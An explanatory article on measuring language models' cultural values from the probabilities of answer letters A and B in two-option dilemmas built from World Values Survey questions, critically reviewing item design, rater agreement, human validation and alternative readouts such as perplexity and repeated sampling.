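# Measuring a language model's cultural values from answer probabilities in forced-choice dilemmas

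## The survey, the cultural map and the model's next-token probabilities

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text that reflects particular attitudes toward religion, family, authority and trust. Researchers often describe these attitudes by giving the model questions from an international values survey, recording what it writes, and plotting the result on a map beside the averages of real countries. A newer method gives the model a short dilemma with two options, A and B, and measures the probabilities it assigns to the two letters before it writes anything. *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) applied this method to the best-known map of cultural values, and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) extended the work soon after.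 Both papers tested the same three open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in versions with 3 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

### The survey and its map

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run since 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. In each country, interviewers give a representative sample the same questionnaire, face to face and in the local language. The questions cover religion, work, family, politics, national identity and happiness. Fieldwork takes place in waves, and the seventh ran from 2017 to 2022. The European Values Study, a sister project, shares a core of questions with the WVS. Its *new dataset versions* notice gives the joint total for those years as more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions.

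Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condensed the survey into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from Traditional to Secular-Rational values. Societies near the Traditional end attach great importance to religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and they reject divorce and abortion; societies near the other end have the opposite preferences. The horizontal axis runs from Survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to Self-Expression values, which prioritise well-being, tolerance of minorities and a say in public decisions. Dang and Masud call the Secular-Rational and Self-Expression ends positive, but only to fix a sign in their arithmetic. The map's makers do favour those ends, describing humanity's movement towards them as "an emancipatory moral progression" in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map*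 (2023) announcement.

Ten survey questions determine a country's position on both axes. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the map from 393,536 individual responses, following the survey's published procedure. They first standardised the answers so that a ten-point scale would not count for more than a two-point scale. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most across respondents, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. They rotated the two axes so that each question tends to weigh heavily on one axis and lightly on the other. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores on each axis.

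The two axes summarise differences between countries much better than differences between individuals. They account for 39% of the variation among individual responses in the reconstruction by Tao and colleagues, but for more than 70% of the differences between countries on key variables, according to the World Values Survey's *Values Change the World* brochure. A model that is "close to Denmark" on the map is close to the average of Danish respondents, who can be far apart individually.

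| Question, in plain words | Scale | Answer at the positive pole |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional to Secular-Rational** | | |
| How important is God in your life? | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | Not important |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? (autonomy index) | −2 to 2 | Independence, determination |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | Justifiable |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | Not proud |
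| Would greater respect for authority be a good thing? | 1 (good), 2 (don't mind), 3 (bad) | Bad |
| **Survival to Self-Expression** | | |
| Which national goals matter most? (post-materialist index) | 1 to 3 | A say in government, free speech |
| How happy are you? | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | Happy |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | Justifiable |
| Have you signed a petition? | 1 (have), 2 (might), 3 (never would) | Have signed |
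| Can you trust most people? | 1 (yes), 2 (need to be very careful) | Yes |

Two of the rows are indices that combine several answers. For the autonomy index, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list of eleven. According to the question sheet *Inglehart's values*, only four of these affect the score: obedience and religious faith lower it, and independence and determination raise it. For the post-materialist index, respondents name the most important and second most important of four aims for their country. Keeping order and fighting rising prices count towards Survival, while giving people more say and protecting free speech count towards Self-Expression.

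### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. This score is the token's logit. Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, describe the steps in between: the model turns each token of the input into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a series of layers, where a mechanism called self-attention gives more weight to the parts of the input that bear on the prediction. The logits come out at the end. They can be any positive or negative numbers, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

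$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, Yes, No and Perhaps, with logits of 5, 4 and 2. Softmax gives them probabilities of roughly 71%, 26% and 3.5%. To write text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again for the next token. Before applying softmax, the software divides all the logits by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. At 0.7, which Dang and colleagues used when they wanted generated text, Yes rises to about 80%. Tao and colleagues' survey used a temperature of 0, at which the software in effect always takes the top token. The model in the example would then write Yes every time, and its answers would look the same as those of a model that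 gave Yes a probability of 99%.

One property of softmax makes the probability method possible. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits,

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{z_A - z_B},$$

whatever scores the other tokens receive. A researcher can therefore compare A with B and leave out everything else in the vocabulary, including the tokens that would open a refusal. The comparison always yields a number. It does so even when the model gives both letters almost no probability and would in practice have written something else.

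### What instruction tuning and refusal training change

A language model is first trained on very large amounts of text, after which it continues whatever text it receives in the same style. Given one survey question, it may well write the next question instead of answering. Instruction tuning is a later, smaller round of training on example requests with suitable replies, after which the model mostly responds to requests. Developers usually add training on human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model is trained to make the kind they favour more probable. Some of this later work, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline certain requests or to answer with a disclaimer, such as that it has no personal beliefs. Survey questions about God or abortion tend to trigger these responses. The three models in the 2026 papers are all instruction-tuned.

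The later rounds of training change the content of a model's answers as well as their form. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with American opinion polls and scored the match from 0 to 1. Of five ideological groups, OpenAI's untuned model davinci matched moderates best, at 0.792. The tuned text-davinci-003 matched liberals best, at 0.721, but matched all five groups less well than davinci did. Its answers were also so much less varied that they gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Tao and colleagues suspect that human feedback also helped make GPT-3.5-turbo's values more secular than GPT-3's, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about the training to confirm this. A chat model's value score therefore reflects its developers' tuning as well as the text it first learned from.

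### No single opinion to record

A survey records the one answer a respondent gives to a question, but a model's answer can be measured in several ways. From the same prompt, a researcher can take the probabilities of the answer letters, the likelihood of each whole answer, or a piece of generated text, and these measurements may disagree. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that in instruction-tuned models, the first-token probabilities do not match the answers the models go on to write. Results can also vary with the task. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested five leading models of the time on two value questionnaires and a set of hiring decisions, and concluded that evaluations of cultural alignment are unreliable.

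The researcher even chooses who the respondent is. Questions about national pride or signing petitions don't apply to a model, so Tao and colleagues began each prompt by telling the model that it was "an average human being". The model can then answer, but its answers are its portrayal of an average person. Dang and Masud describe a situation and ask "What will you do (A/B)?" without specifying a respondent. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity, but they do not regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people involved in making them. On any of these views, a "cultural position" is a property of a model, a question and a readout taken together.

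Dang and Masud change both the question and the readout used in ordinary survey prompting. They describe a company that is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, rather than asking how important God is in the model's life. Option A supports the policy and option B opposes it. They then take the logits of the two letters, rather than a written answer, and convert them to probabilities that sum to one. The probing score is the probability of the option at the positive pole, and they later use it to compute map coordinates.

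Their first reason is that direct questions lead to refusals and noncommittal answers from the middle of the scale, which is easy to check. Their second is that they think generated text is only a surface that hides the model's underlying values. This is harder to accept as it stands, because the letter probabilities come from the same tuned model and the same final layer as the text, and applying softmax does not make them a better guide to those values.

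Posing dilemmas and reading answer probabilities are also separate changes. Santurkar and colleagues read letter probabilities for ordinary poll questions, and a study could instead ask for written answers to dilemmas. When a model lands further out on the map with dilemmas than with direct questions, as happened in 2026, either change could be responsible.

### Earlier probes of this kind

Researchers were measuring values from probabilities before chat models became common. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) rewrote survey questions as sentences with a missing word. In a sentence about having enough time for personal or home life, for example, they compared the log probabilities of "important" and "unimportant" as the missing word. They tested three multilingual models built to fill in missing words (mBERT,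 XLM and XLM-R) in 13 languages, using each language to represent one country, such as Romanian for Romania. The scores differed between languages but agreed only weakly with the matching countries' survey results. Arora and colleagues left the cultural map for later work and dropped the post-materialist questions because they did not fit the fill-in format.

Their score was the log probability of one word minus that of the other. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, so this score equals the difference between the two logits. The 2026 probing score is the same kind of difference, mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

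Santurkar and colleagues applied the approach to multiple-choice polls. They took 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, labelled the options with letters, and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They reported the probability of refusal separately and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. They wanted a full distribution of answers to compare with the distributions among Americans overall and in 60 demographic groups.

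In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) returned to sentences with a missing word to study how further training changes a model's answers. They gave 237 survey-derived sentences to mT5, a multilingual model without chat tuning, applied softmax over the whole vocabulary, and compared the probabilities of two candidate words for each gap. Further training on as few as 2,000 sentences, from sources such as news articles, the Bible or the Quran, changed between 7% and 43% of the answers, depending on the source and the languages. Before that training, pairs of the three mT5 sizes gave the same answer to about 80% of the questions on average, but the answers correlated poorly with human survey data. Agreement between models therefore did not show that the probe had captured the values of the language's speakers.

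Both 2026 papers take their method of reading answer probabilities from Choenni and colleagues, and cite them for the argument that direct value questions trigger a model's safety training. The mT5 experiments can support the probability calculation but not that argument, since a model without chat tuning has no trained refusals to avoid. Dang and Masud applied the method to chat-tuned models, combined it with dilemmas, and used it to measure values on the two axes of the cultural map.

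## Turning survey questions into two-option dilemmas

A dilemma can replace a survey question only if both answers depend on the same value. If the answer to the dilemma depends on something else, the probabilities of A and B still produce a score, but it doesn't measure that value. Dang and colleagues wrote 600 dilemmas to replace the survey questions. They used half of them for testing and checked that half with raters and human respondents.

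### From ten questions to 600 dilemmas

Dang and colleagues started from the ten questions that determine a country's position on the cultural map and placed each in the three settings of family, workplace and law. They took the settings from the economist Douglass North's work on institutions, reasoning that cultural values show up differently among relatives than in more distant, rule-bound relationships.

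Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, drafted the scenarios. The researchers' prompt reduced each survey question to a low and a high value. For the question about authority, the low value was favouring more respect for authority and the high value was favouring less. The prompt required two scenarios for every combination of question and setting. Each scenario had to present a realistic conflict in which a character must choose between the two values, with exactly two options in random order. One run of the prompt yields 60 scenarios, so the researchers needed more than ten runs to have spare scenarios to discard.

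They then selected dilemmas by hand so that each one forced a choice along the intended axis and the set covered varied situations without near-duplicates. The final 600 dilemmas are in English, with 200 in each setting. They used half to find steering vectors, which are directions inside the model that push its answers towards one pole, and the other half to measure the models.

Some survey questions are easier than others to turn into dilemmas. Respect for authority works well because people can choose to defer to a boss or to overrule one. Happiness is harder because the survey records how happy people are, which is hardly something they decide. The prompt still gave Gemini "Not very happy" and "Very happy" as the two values a character must choose between. Nobody picks unhappiness for its own sake, so a scenario needs something else on that side, such as duty. The post-materialist question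 also changes when converted, since survey respondents rank goals for their country, while the characters in the dilemmas make choices about their own lives.

### The religious-holidays example

Converting a survey question into a dilemma can change its meaning, even when the question seems to convert well. In the published example, a company may replace religious holidays with elective ones. Dang and Masud pair this dilemma with the question about God, while the later paper pairs it with a question about the importance of religion, which is not one of the ten questions.

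Supporting the plan is presumably the Secular-Rational answer, but a religious person could easily give it. A devout Hindu whose employer closes for Christmas and Easter would gain days off for Hindu festivals. An atheist might oppose the plan because their whole family is at home over Christmas. Others might decide mainly on whether the office can run with staff away at different times, or whether the law already fixes the holidays. Someone who tends to go along with proposals would support this one regardless of their religious beliefs.

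A chat model might also choose support because elective holidays accommodate every faith and developers often train models to be inclusive. The score would then count inclusiveness toward religious minorities as a lack of religiosity.

Dang and Masud concede part of the problem in a footnote, noting that law or company policy may decide a choice in the legal and workplace settings. Those two settings supply two thirds of the dilemmas. Averaging over the roughly 30 test dilemmas per survey question helps somewhat, because considerations that favour the positive pole in one dilemma can favour the negative pole in another. But averaging does not remove the effect of a consideration that favours the same pole in nearly every dilemma. A general preference for individual choice could easily have this effect, because the option that leaves people free to decide will often be at the positive pole.

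### Three raters and 300 items

Three raters checked the test items: a 32-year-old woman from India, a 25-year-old man from Vietnam and the language model Claude Opus 4.7. An item passed if it fitted its topic and setting, if neither option was morally preferable, and if the situation was plausible in daily life. By majority vote, 296 of the 300 items passed (98.7%), and 239 (79.7%) passed unanimously. All four rejected items belong to the Traditional to Secular-Rational axis, where dilemmas about religion caused most of the problems. Most objections concerned neutrality. Opus rated 25 items as biased towards one option, one human rater found 15, and the other found none.

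Any two raters gave the same verdict on 85% to 87% of the items, but the agreement coefficients were close to zero. The usual coefficient for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each kept the same pass rate but handed out verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When both raters pass more than 90% of the items, chance agreement is already very high. For the two human raters, $p_o$ was 0.873 and $p_e$ works out at about 0.880, which gives a kappa of −0.06. Dang and colleagues attribute the low values to this well-known effect and rely on the pass rate instead.

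They are right that kappa is unstable here, because the denominator is only 0.12 and a few verdicts can move the result a long way. But a kappa near zero also means that the raters objected to different items. From the published percentages, we can work out that the two human raters rejected 25 and 13 items, with none in common, and that Opus rejected 27, including four of the 25. If all three had rejected these numbers of items at random, between four and five items would have drawn two objections, so the majority vote would still have passed about 296.

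Some researchers use a version of kappa that is less affected when most verdicts are the same. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, had four annotators check scenarios that set a cultural norm against a personal preference, and reported 96.3% agreement and an adjusted kappa of 0.926. With two possible verdicts, the adjusted kappa is $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the raw agreement. The same formula would give Dang and colleagues a much higher kappa, between 0.71 and 0.75. But because it only rescales the raw agreement, it cannot show whether the raters recognised the same faults.

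The check makes it unlikely that the test set is full of absurd or plainly one-sided items. It is weak evidence about subtler faults, because the raters showed almost no shared ability to find them. Mixing in a few deliberately bad items would have tested whether the raters could spot them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a more demanding check, in which the rater has to name the value and so cannot pass an item by default. GPT-4o independently assigned each of ten dilemmas to one of five survey variables, and the researchers compared its assignments with their own.

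### What 65 respondents chose

Dang and colleagues also surveyed 65 Vietnamese participants online. Each participant answered the ten survey questions directly and then 30 dilemmas from the test set, three for each question. If a dilemma measures the same value as its survey question, people whose direct answer is closer to the positive pole should choose the positive-pole option more often.

The researchers tested this in two ways. A Spearman correlation compares respondents' ranking on the direct question with their ranking by number of positive-pole choices (0 to 3). A logistic regression predicts each choice from the direct answer, accounting for how often each dilemma draws positive-pole choices. The p-values below are corrected for testing ten questions.

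| Survey question | Rank correlation | p (correlation) | p (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional to Secular-Rational** | | | |
| Importance of God | 0.65 | <0.001 | 0.836 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | <0.001 | 0.897 |
| Autonomy of children | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.633 |
| National pride | 0.12 | 0.436 | 0.633 |
| Abortion | 0.07 | 0.580 | 0.001 |
| **Survival to Self-Expression** | | | |
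| Homosexuality | 0.57 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Happiness | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.632 |
| Signing petitions | 0.13 | 0.436 | 0.534 |
| Post-materialism | −0.11 | 0.436 | 0.838 |
| Trust | −0.30 | 0.034 | 0.534 |

Six of the ten questions are significant on at least one test, and Dang and colleagues conclude that the dilemmas capture the intended values where the match between question and dilemma is well defined. The six include trust, even though its correlation is negative, because the correlation test is two-sided. Dang and colleagues describe the direct score as directional, so a negative correlation should mean that respondents who trust most people chose the trusting option less often. At face value, the trust dilemmas measure the opposite of what they should.

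A coding error is another possible explanation for trust's negative correlation. The survey codes trust as 1 and caution as 2, so failing to reverse the score would make a positive relationship look negative. But the survey codes happiness and petition signing in the same reversed way, and their correlations were positive, though not significant. Dang and colleagues do not comment on the negative sign. Until someone explains it, trust should not count as support, which leaves five of the ten questions as support.

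The two tests also disagree more than one would expect, given that they use the same choices. For abortion, the correlation is close to zero and only the regression supports the result. For God and authority, the correlations of 0.65 and 0.58 should produce a clear effect in the regression, but its p-values are above 0.8. Only homosexuality passes both tests. The evidence therefore seems good for homosexuality, fairly good for God, authority and autonomy, and unclear for abortion.

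Dang and colleagues offer an explanation for three of the four questions without a detectable link. The happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty and do not measure how people feel. The national-pride dilemmas contrast nationalism with cosmopolitanism, although a person can be both proud of their country and cosmopolitan. The post-materialist dilemmas concern individual lives instead of national priorities. Dang and colleagues argue that these items capture the broader axis, even if they don't match the wording of the question. They may be right, but testing this would require comparing people's choices with their position on the whole axis, and the published results cover only individual questions. The study could also easily have missed a weak link, because with 65 respondents a correlation must exceed roughly 0.24 to be significant even before the correction.

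The results are much weaker for the Survival to Self-Expression axis than for the other axis. Only its homosexuality dilemmas have a demonstrated link in the right direction, even though all 150 of its items passed the raters' majority vote. Recognising that a scenario is about trust is evidently easier than writing one in which trust decides the answer. The respondents also came from only one of Dang and colleagues' four target countries, and there is no comparable evidence for the other three, Denmark, India and Mexico.

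### What a good item needs

The holiday dilemma shows why an item should put one value in conflict and keep other considerations out. How hard this is depends partly on the starting point. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) started from everyday actions, such as eating a food you dislike. GPT-4 turned each action into a dilemma (a friend has cooked the dish with great effort), described what could go wrong with either choice, and only then listed the values at stake for everyone involved. The researchers reduced more than 50,000 drafts to 1,360 dilemmas covering 301 values.

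Dilemmas written this way are lifelike, but each option involves several values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure involves six values, among them honesty, courage and love, while silence involves three, among them independence and privacy. A model that chooses disclosure could be responding to any of the six. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses real-world dilemmas and has a language model label each option with its single dominant value. This simplifies the labels, but the options still involve the same mix of values.

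In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) started from survey questions, as Dang and colleagues later did. For each question, GPT-4-turbo wrote ten short situations, each with two actions that people with opposite answers might take. In the example for the importance of family, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the two actions are to start preparing a room or to suggest an assisted-living home nearby. Someone devoted to their family could choose either, depending on money, space and how much nursing the parents need. GPT-4 screened the items for realism, relevance and fit, but the researchers did not examine all of them and report no human answers. They found a weak link between models' survey answers and their ratings of these actions, which could come from inconsistent models or from poor items.

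The two options should also be about equally respectable. If one sounds kinder or more responsible, a chat model may choose it for that reason alone. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), two language models each rated 100 personality questionnaire statements 30 times for social desirability, on a scale from 1 to 9, so that the researchers could pair statements with similar ratings. Rating a dilemma's options this way would give more information than a single pass or fail for neutrality. The ratings would have to come from several cultures, though, because Danish and Indian readers, for example, may disagree about whether an option is respectable, and the cultural map partly measures that kind of disagreement.

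The order, length and tone of the options can also affect the score. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had three experts review the resulting 224 dilemmas, which cover two closely related axes. In an audit of their own items, they found that the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 they could classify, and that second options were on average longer and more hedged. Their main experiment kept the order fixed, so a model that tends to choose second or longer options would look more secular and emancipated than it is. Dang and colleagues avoid the position problem by assigning the poles to A and B at random, but they don't report comparing the options' length or tone.

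Other studies don't limit the model to choosing one of two options. Shen and colleagues had models rate each action separately, so that both could score high. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Sri Lankan values, lets a model answer that both statements are justifiable, or neither. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) gives ten options for each of 2,182 dilemmas from *CDEval* (2023), an earlier collection of cultural scenarios. Each option represents a cultural region from GLOBE, a research project on organisational culture in 62 societies. Ten options can reveal more than a position between two poles. But a language model wrote the options to represent what regions such as Confucian Asia would advise, and a single human annotator judged whether all ten were reasonable for their regions.

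It is easier to check whether the dilemmas' topics are realistic than whether the dilemmas are balanced. Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their conflicts and ask who was in the wrong, found the three most similar dilemmas for each post, and judged about half of these 90 dilemmas to match. They also found that GPT-4 had written more dilemmas about Survival and Self-Expression than about Traditional and Secular-Rational themes such as religion and authority. Dang and colleagues prevented this imbalance by asking Gemini for the same number of scenarios on every survey question, although Gemini still chose the situations.

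The choice of situations has a large effect on the score. Didenko and colleagues used one dilemma for each combination of seven themes, four roles and eight facets of the two axes. Averaged over twenty models, the share of answers at the counted pole was 0.80 when the model judged another person's behaviour and 0.57 when it acted as an agent. By theme, the share ranged from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family. No mixture of situations is obviously correct, and a researcher could defend many besides equal parts of family, workplace and law.

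An item can meet all these conditions and still fail to track anyone's values, so it also needs human answers. Didenko and colleagues have no human answers for GYROval, so they only compare models with one another. Borah and colleagues gave their scenarios to people in five countries and found that participants agreed least when they judged their own culture. Researchers who want a human reference for a dilemma therefore need the spread of answers within a country as well as the majority choice.

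Human answers can also decide which items to keep. Didenko and colleagues describe Value Portrait (2025), a dataset of possible replies to real users' questions. Respondents rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. Value Portrait counted a reply as a measure of a value only if these ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the respondents' scores on an established values questionnaire. GPT-4o had earlier been asked to write replies that expressed particular values, but it succeeded only 11.25% of the time. Dang and colleagues gave Gemini much the same task but did not use their human results to drop any dilemmas, so the trust, happiness and national-pride items still contribute to every map position they report.

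## Reading the choice from the logits of A and B

Dang and Masud put each dilemma into a fixed template with the situation, two options labelled "Option A" and "Option B", and the question "What will you do (A/B)?"

### From prompt to score

The procedure has five steps for each dilemma:

1. The software decides at random which pole gets the letter A and records the decision.
2. The model processes the whole prompt once, in what is called a forward pass, which produces the logits for the first token of the reply.
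3. The software picks out the logits of the tokens A and B and ignores all the others.
4. It looks up which letter stood for which pole. The two logits become $z_{pos}$, for the option at the positive pole, and $z_{neg}$, for the other option.
5. It applies softmax to these two logits alone.

The result is the probing score,

$$P = \frac{e^{z_{pos}}}{e^{z_{pos}} + e^{z_{neg}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{pos} - z_{neg})}}.$$

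Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{z_{pos}}$ gives the second form, which shows that P depends only on the difference between the logits. Suppose the answer supporting elective holidays has a logit of 21.5 and the answer opposing them has a logit of 20. The difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.223, and P is 1/1.223, or about 0.82. Logits of 3.5 and 2 would give the same P. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a difference of −1.5 gives about 0.18.

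P changes quickly around 0.5 and slowly near 0 and 1. Raising the logit difference from 0 to 1.5 adds 0.32 to P, but raising it from 3 to 4.5 adds less than 0.04. This matters because Dang and Masud average P, not the logit difference, over many dilemmas. Two dilemmas with a difference of 3 each have an average P of 0.95. If one has a difference of 6 and the other 0, the average difference is still 3, but the average P is only 0.75. A high average P therefore requires a clear preference in most dilemmas, not just extreme preferences in a few.

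Dang and colleagues use logits because they involve no sampling noise. The same prompt gives the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so even a shift from 0.82 to 0.80 is visible. This helped when they searched for the layers where steering works best, which required measuring small changes in P for one layer after another. The method also takes little compute. Each of the two papers reports about 18 hours on NVIDIA T4s, which are modest chips by current standards.

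### What the rescaling discards

P compares only the two letters, so it doesn't measure how likely the model was to answer with either one. The table shows two cases with the same logit difference of 1.5.

| First token of the reply | Model about to answer | Model about to write something else |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the positive-pole option | 73.6% | 2.45% |
| Letter of the negative-pole option | 16.4% | 0.55% |
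| Both letters together | 90% | 3% |
| All other tokens | 10% | 97% |
| **Probing score P** | **0.82** | **0.82** |

In the first case, P is a good summary of what the model is about to do. In the second, the reply will probably begin with a word such as "I" or "This", and P describes only the three replies in a hundred that would begin with A or B. The other replies might be refusals ("I can't make this decision for you") or choices ("I would go with option B"). If the reply is a choice, the letter comes several tokens later, when its probability may be quite different.

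A study can fix this by reporting the total probability of the valid answers, $M = p_A + p_B$, alongside P. The probability that the reply begins with the positive-pole letter is $M \times P$. Neither of the 2026 papers reports M.

The omission weakens one of Dang and Masud's main arguments for dilemmas, which is that direct survey questions lead to refusals. They took written answers to the direct questions but letter probabilities for the dilemmas, and letter probabilities don't show whether the model would have refused. M would test the argument properly, because it should be high for most of the 300 test items if dilemmas really lead to choices where survey questions lead to disclaimers.

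M can also change between conditions. If a country prompt makes a model more likely to refuse, P describes a smaller share of the model's possible replies than it did without the prompt, so a change in P is harder to interpret.

It seems better to keep dilemmas with a low M than to drop them. Low totals are probably most common for subjects such as abortion and religion, so dropping these items would tilt the remaining set towards uncontroversial topics. It also seems better to report the median of M and the share of items below some threshold, and to check whether the average P changes when the low items are left out.

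### Choices that change the logits

The technical details below affect both M and P. Neither paper states how it handled them, so a reader would have to look in the code released with the second paper.

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Software normally uses the model's chat template to add these markers to a prompt, ending with the one that opens the model's turn. Without them, even a chat model may continue the dilemma as a document instead of answering it. Shen and colleagues used each chat model's own template, and simply joined the pieces of the prompt for models without chat tuning.

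Dang and Masud end their question with "(A/B)", which suggests a one-letter reply, but they don't explicitly instruct the model to give one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how much an explicit format helps. Eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice exam questions, and human annotators read 1,000 of the written replies to identify the chosen option. The most probable first letter agreed with the annotators' reading at a kappa of 0.94 when the prompt prescribed an answer format, but only 0.75 when it did not. Exam questions are unlikely to prompt refusals, so agreement could well be lower for dilemmas about values.

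A researcher can force the opening of the reply by writing its first words and letting the model continue. One of the three prompt styles used by Shen and colleagues begins the reply with "Certainly! I would select option", after which almost any continuation other than a letter would be odd. This pushes M towards 1 but removes the model's chance to refuse. P then measures what the model would choose if it had already agreed to choose, so M without the forced opening is still worth reporting.

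Another of their styles puts a solved example before the question (asking which animal lives in the water, with the answer "D. Fish"). This demonstrates the format without mentioning values. But with only two options, the example's answer has to be one of the two letters, which might make the model favour that letter.

Most models have separate tokens, with separate logits, for "A" at the start of a text and "A" with a space in front of it. Shen and colleagues found that some models, such as Bloomz, give more probability to the versions with a space. They measured the effect with the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the most probable answer changes between two set-ups. Switching between the two sets of tokens could produce a mismatch rate above 0.5, even with the same model and prompt.

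For example, suppose "A" has a logit of 10 without a leading space and 14 with one, and "B" has 11 and 12. Without the space, B is more probable and option A scores 0.27. With the space, A is more probable and scores 0.88. Adding up the probabilities of both versions of each letter gives A a score of 0.85, close to the second result, because the versions with a space are much more probable here. Shen and colleagues took both versions into account. A researcher who uses only one has to choose the version that fits the position. At the start of a reply, this is usually the version without a space. After a forced opening that ends in "option", it is usually the version with a space.

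The letter A is also an English word, so the probability of A includes the probability of replies that begin with the word but don't choose an option, such as "A difficult decision". Randomly assigning the poles to the letters spreads this effect over both poles, as it does for other kinds of option-order bias, but doesn't remove it from any single dilemma.

### Whole answers and repeated sampling

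Two other common readouts use more of the reply than its first token. One scores the complete text of each option. If answer $i$ consists of the tokens $w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,n_i}$ and $x$ is the prompt, its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{ppl}_i = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n_i} p(w_{i,t} \mid x, w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,t-1})\right)^{-1/n_i}.$$

Perplexity is low when the model finds the text likely. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps a long answer from losing merely because it multiplies more numbers below one. Shen and colleagues divide each inverse by the sum over all the answers:

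$$P^{seq}_i = \frac{\mathrm{ppl}_i^{-1}}{\sum_j \mathrm{ppl}_j^{-1}}.$$

Scoring the full text of each answer gives the same result as the letter method if the answers are one token long. For longer answers, the score also reflects how likely the model is to produce the wording. This method works for models that can't follow instructions, but the model has to process every answer as well as the prompt. The method also requires the probabilities of tokens that the researcher supplies, which many commercial services don't return.

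This method's scores and P are on different scales. Shen and colleagues score the letter together with the option text, as in "A. Strongly agree". Once the letter is in place, a model can copy the rest from the prompt, so each copied token has a probability close to 1. Suppose both answers are 12 tokens long and only their letters differ appreciably in probability, with the same logit difference of 1.5 as before. Taking the geometric mean divides this difference by 12, which lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.53. The preferred option stays the same, but a map based on these scores would put the model much closer to the centre. This compression may also partly explain why Shen and colleagues found that whole-answer scores shifted least when they changed the prompt.

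The other readout is repeated sampling. The model writes $N$ replies, software or a person determines the choice in each, and the score is the share of replies that choose the positive-pole option:

$$P^{text} = \frac{n_{pos}}{N}.$$

Sampling works with any model that produces text, and it shows refusals and problems that letter probabilities can't. Annotators in the study by Molfese and colleagues found replies in which the model argued for one option and then named another, or gave the letter of one option with the text of a different one.

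Scoring from sampled replies adds noise and takes more computing time. If the true probability is 0.82, the standard error is 0.12 with 10 replies and about 0.04 with 100. Reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 1,500 replies per dilemma. With Dang and Masud's limit of 128 tokens per reply, even 10 replies can require 1,280 generation steps, while the letter method needs a single pass.

Temperature also changes the result. Shen and colleagues point out that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. If there is only one other option, that temperature lowers the 10% to about 4%. At a temperature of 1, the chance of the option never appearing in five samples would be 59%. They used ten samples at a temperature of 1 in their own experiments.

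Researchers must also decide how to count replies without a valid answer. Shen and colleagues divide each such reply equally among the options. If half the replies are refusals and the other half favour the positive pole at a rate of 0.82, the combined score is 0.66. A model that refuses often therefore looks moderate, so researchers should report the share of refusals here too.

### Which models researchers can read

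Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can see all of its logits. The method therefore works for any model with published weights (the trained parameters), such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For closed models, the company decides what its interface returns.

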